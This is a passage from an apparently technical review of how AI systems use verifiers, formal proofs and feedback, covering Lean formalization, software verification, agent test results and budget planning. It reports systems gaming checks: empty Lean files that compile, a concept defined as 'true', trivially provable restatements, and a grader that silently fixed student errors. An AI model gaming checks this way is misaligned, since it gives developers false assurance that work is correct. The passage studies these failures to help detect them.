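The remaining risk is that a formal statement doesn't mean what its author intended. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set reaches a maximum. A faithful version requires one point x where f(x) is at least as large as f(y) for every y in the set. A second version is false because it doesn't exclude the empty set. A third reverses the order of the quantifiers and requires only that for every y there is some x with f(x) at least as large as f(y). That is trivially true, because x can be y.

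All three are well-formed Lean statements. A model would never prove the false one, so that mistake would become apparent, but it would prove the trivial one almost immediately.

Repeated sampling can select a proof of the wrong theorem if the same model writes both the statement and the proof. Suppose 95% of attempts state a hard theorem correctly, and 1% of those contain a valid proof. The other 5% state something trivial, and 90% of those contain a valid proof. Only 17% of the attempts with valid proofs would prove the intended theorem, and drawing more samples wouldn't change that share.

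Real systems have made even cruder mistakes. In the first run that *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes, all five Lean files were empty, and an empty file compiles without errors. The developers then required each file to contain a definition, and the system wrote one that defined the mathematical concept as "true". Later safeguards let through a correct definition with no theorem, and a theorem that covered only one direction of an equivalence.

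*FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether translation into Lean preserves mistakes. The researchers took reasoning steps that people had marked as valid, made false versions of them, and gave both versions to eight translation systems. One valid step went from 3^x = 5 to 3^(x+2) = 45, and the false version replaced 45 with 51. A model called Kimina then declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and any conclusion follows from an impossible premise, so the false step became provable.

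The four models trained specifically for translation often turned false steps into provable statements, and the ones that handled correct steps best did so most often. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, did so much less often.

Feedback from the compiler can cause the same problem. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that checks students' proofs. Experts judged that the system misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, a student had made a small error, such as leaving out a transpose so that two matrices had incompatible dimensions. The Lean statement couldn't compile with the error in it, so the system corrected the error instead of reporting it.

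Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured how often Lean translations of university-level theorems compile but don't preserve the original meaning. Their GPT-5.2 agent could revise its translations using Lean's error messages. It got 87.2% of 227 statements to compile, but two judges accepted only 57.7% as faithful. Human reviewers confirmed most of the rejections. Lean's feedback accounted for most of the agent's gain in compiling, but nearly half of that gain came from translations judged unfaithful.

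Newer models make far fewer of these mistakes. With a single attempt each, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced translations that a judge accepted 83% of the time. A closer review found translation errors in only 4 of the judge's 54 rejections, so most of the rejections were the judge's mistakes.

For Fermat's Last Theorem, a program confirmed that the statement matched the one already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. A new theorem has no such reference, so someone has to read the statement and the definitions behind it, which is still far less work than reading 13 million lines of proof.

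### Proofs about existing software

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with Anthropic's partner Theorem. The project started from fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs and check for crashes. These tests can miss faults that appear only on untested inputs. The project turned the tests into formal specifications, and Claude proved that the programs met them.

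The proofs cover 239 entry points, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They guarantee a normal exit, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion, for every input under 64 MB in a modeled computing environment. The Russian news site OpenNET reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that the proofs run to about 180 million lines and that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

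A library that decompresses a file into the wrong text without crashing would satisfy the same specification. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines a logic bug as behavior that conflicts with the unwritten rules for how software should work, and notes that automated tools rarely flag such bugs. Ruling them out takes a fuller specification. In an example from OpenNET, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's zlib compression code conforms to its published standard.

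A proof can also describe something other than the real program. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) recounts a test in which researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a data store that keeps copies on several machines. Claude returned essentially the textbook version of the algorithm Etcd uses. It passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Such formal models written by leading LLMs scored near 100% on syntax but about 46% on agreement with the real program.

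Anthropic worked from compiled code, which avoids relying on a model's interpretation of the source but still requires an accurate description of the processor. An Ethereum Foundation review of another Lean verification lists similar assumptions, including a correct translation of the processor's official specification.

### Software agents with and without test results

Most software comes with tests that cover only some of its behavior. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much test results help agents. Three models had five attempts at each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, in which an agent works by typing commands.

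The researchers compared parallel sampling with sequential refinement, in which each new attempt began with a summary of the previous one. Without test results, the agent itself chose among its parallel attempts, and the sequential method returned its last attempt. With test results, both methods returned any attempt that passed, and the sequential agent also learned whether its previous attempt had failed.

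| Model | One attempt | Parallel, no tests | Sequential, no tests | Parallel, with tests | Sequential, with tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.9% | 74.7% | 73.0% | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% | 79.2% | 73.0% | 87.1% | 93.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 59.4% | 62.9% | 61.8% | 74.1% | 77.6% |
| Average | 68.2% | 72.3% | 69.3% | 82.0% | 87.1% |

Without tests, choosing among parallel attempts gained about 4 of the 14 points that perfect selection would have gained. Revision without test results gained only 1 point on average and made GPT-5.4 slightly worse. With test results, revision beat parallel sampling by 5 points, so the feedback must have led to solutions that independent attempts didn't find. That lead depends on keeping any attempt that passes, but on the paper's other measure, pass@1, parallel sampling leads 82.0% to 76.9%.

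The same tests selected and graded the answer, so the last two columns show oracle selection. A developer with less thorough tests would lose some of this gain because wrong programs would pass, as in the 2024 study of resampled code.

Performance on longer tasks also depends on what the agent stores outside its context. Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 play 25 unfamiliar games from ARC-AGI-3, whose rules it had to work out as it played. Its average score was 43.3 when it couldn't update its notes, 59.3 when it could, and 77.5 when it could also write its own tools and instructions, so part of the gain came from better tools rather than better memory. The same system has since scored perfectly on these games with Claude Opus 5.

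### Learning from repeated feedback

Success over several independent attempts doesn't show how well a model uses feedback. Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Seq@K*, measure feedback use directly as the share of tasks a model solves within K attempts when it receives feedback after each failure. They tested 16 models on seven benchmarks. Across 26 combinations of model and benchmark, the gain from four more independent attempts had a correlation of −0.08 with the gain from four attempts with feedback.

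Feedback can widen the gap between models, which matters when choosing one. On HumanEval Pro, a set of programming tasks, the best and worst models differed by 10.8 points after five independent attempts and by 51.7 points when they could see which tests had failed. In a simulation that selected a model using ten tasks, selecting by independent attempts led to 70.8% success with feedback on new tasks, compared with 96.8% when selecting by three attempts with feedback.

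Some models made little use of feedback. Qwen3 Coder Flash resubmitted the same program in 48% of its revisions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. Telling Sonnet only that its program had failed raised its success by 17 to 26 points over independent attempts. The same statement changed the success of Qwen3 Coder Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 by at most 3.3 points. Sonnet could apparently work out the fault once it knew there was one, so its difficulty was noticing the failure.

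Yen and colleagues also had a language model label 842 revisions from four benchmarks by whether they addressed all the feedback (44%), some of it (34%) or none (22%). Many revisions that addressed everything still failed because they broke a requirement the previous attempt had met. This was much more common in tasks with many written criteria than in programming, so it probably matters most for work with the weakest checks.

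### Dividing a fixed budget

A developer with a fixed budget can use it for more samples, a second model or more checking. Iyengar built a planner, SPLIT, that chooses among these based on a pilot, typically 8 to 64 graded samples per task on a set of tasks. It uses the pilot to estimate how hard the tasks are, how often the models fail on the same tasks, and how often the verifier is wrong. It then predicts the success of each possible plan and picks the plan with the highest prediction.

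The predictions can be quite inaccurate without spoiling the choice. Let A be the plan with the highest prediction and B the plan that is really best. Define a plan's error as its predicted success minus its true success. Since A's prediction is at least as high as B's,

true success of B − true success of A ≤ error for A − error for B

If every prediction is 8 points too high, the ranking of plans doesn't change, so the planner still picks the best one. On programming contests, Iyengar's largest prediction errors averaged 3.2 to 8.5 points, depending on the budget, but the chosen plan fell only 0.2 to 1.2 points short of the best one.

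Across seven benchmarks, a version of the planner came within 0.8 points of the best plan in hindsight. Simple rules did well in some cases and badly in others. Always using the strongest model lost 0.9 points on programming contests but 12 on competition mathematics, where a small budget was too small for even one sample from the large model. The planner drew three samples from a smaller model instead. Asking a judge only once per answer lost 0.1 points on MATH-500 and 2.6 on GPQA, where repeated judgments helped.

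The software-engineering data contain 22 patches for each of 492 issues, and a language model scored every patch. The planner used no filter for one patch, a lenient filter for two, and a stricter one for four or more. It lost 0.3 points on average, compared with 2.6 for a fixed threshold and 3.6 for submitting a random patch.

The planner had to account for a verifier that was more lenient on easy issues. With the same error rates for every issue, its loss rose to 2.4 points. Many of the models in these experiments are old, so the settings may not suit current models. A new pilot would correct for that if its tasks resemble the ones the system will later face.

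### Writing and advice

Writing and advice can't be checked exactly, so much of the recent evidence comes from checklists. DKR, one of Yen and colleagues' benchmarks, contains specialist reasoning tasks whose answers must meet every item on a hidden checklist. No model solved more than about 14% of these tasks in five independent attempts, even when the benchmark's own grader chose among the attempts. A better reward model couldn't have raised that figure, because the samples contained so few good answers.

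Claude Opus 4.7 did much better with guided refinement. It solved none of 30 tasks on its first attempt but half of them within five, using critiques that it wrote itself with access to the checklist. A comparison across five models shows how much this access matters. The figures are the share of the first attempt's failed items that the best later attempt got right:

| What the model received before trying again | Failed items repaired |
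|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.5% |
| Its earlier answers and the fact that they had failed | 34.4% |
| A critique written without the checklist | 36.8% |
| A critique written with the checklist | 73.8% |

A critic that didn't know the criteria was no more useful than another independent attempt. This fits the checklist results from RefineBench, where revealing the criteria closed most of the gap between unaided and guided revision. For a report or advice, listing what a good answer must contain may therefore help more than adding a second critic.

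Clear feedback doesn't always get a model to correct its mistake. In one task, GPT-5.2 played an adviser on side jobs and had instructions to decline unrelated questions. A user asked whether AI makes painting irrelevant, and the model answered. The feedback was that it should have declined. In each revision the model kept its answer and changed only the side job it recommended, so it failed all five times. Gemini 3 Flash received the same kind of feedback and passed on its fourth attempt.

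Shortening the history also made some results worse. When Yen and colleagues replaced the earlier attempts with a summary, success rates fell below those for the full history by 14.4 points on HealthBench, which tests medical advice, 7.2 on research reports and 6.1 on DKR. They changed little on programming and short instruction-following tasks. The summaries probably left out details that the models needed, which outweighed any benefit from a shorter context. A summary of a long document's history should therefore keep the exact requirements and any unresolved comments.

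Language models graded these checklists, so the results don't show which versions people would prefer. In the earlier college essay experiment, human readers stopped seeing improvements while the model's own scores stayed high. A developer who uses checklists or judges to improve writing should have people compare a sample of the final versions with the first drafts.

### Finding out which limit applies

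A developer can identify the limit by running the same tasks under several conditions. This requires a set of typical tasks and a trusted way to grade the results, such as human experts or tests that the system never sees. The grading has to be separate from the verifier that selects answers. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw N answers to each task and grade them all. This gives the accuracy of a single sample and pass@N.
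2. Let the verifier choose from pools of different sizes, and grade its choices.
3. Have the model revise its first draft once without help and once with a complete list of the draft's faults. Count how many wrong drafts it repairs and how many right ones it spoils.
4. Repeat the revision with a long history of drafts and comments, keeping the draft and the list of faults the same.

The results point to different limits:

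| Pattern | Likely limit | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| pass@N is barely higher than single-sample accuracy, and both are low | The samples rarely contain a good answer | A different model, smaller subtasks or feedback between attempts |
| pass@N is high, but the chosen answer is often wrong | The verifier | Better tests, a program for exact constraints, or verifiers with different weaknesses |
| The chosen answer gets worse as N grows | Over-optimisation | Fewer samples or a cap on the effect of high scores |
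| Revision works only with the list of faults | Finding faults, or not knowing the criteria | Show the model the criteria, then use an outside critic if that isn't enough |
| Revision fails even with the list and a short history | Making the repair or preserving what was right | A stronger model, smaller edits, or keeping the old draft unless the new one is better |
| Guided revision works with a short history but not a long one | Using the long context | A current list of requirements and only the latest draft |
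| A summary does worse than the full history | Information missing from the summary | Keep the original instructions and unresolved comments in full |

If the long history does harm, replacing the old drafts with unrelated text, as in the experiment proposed earlier, shows whether length alone is the cause.

With 200 tasks, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 points, so small differences between conditions may be due to chance. The developer should also choose settings on one group of tasks and measure the final result on another. Wang and colleagues had agents improve their own prompts and tools using 45 of the terminal tasks, then tested the changes on 34 others, where average success was 63.2% both before and after.

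Suppose the procedure gives these results for a system that writes long reports:

| Measurement | Success |
|---|---|
| One sample | 40% |
| At least one good answer in eight (pass@8) | 80% |
| Answer chosen from eight | 50% |
| Unaided revision | 42% |
| Revision with a list of faults, short history | 75% |
| Revision with a list of faults, long history | 60% |

Selecting with the verifier adds 10 of the 40 points that perfect selection would add. The model can repair many faults it doesn't find unaided. The long history lowers the score by 15 points. A sensible first step would be to build a better checker that reports which requirements a draft fails, since it could choose among the eight samples and guide the revision. The developer could also send the model only the current requirements, the latest draft and the list of faults, which would avoid most of the loss from the long history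 at almost no expense.
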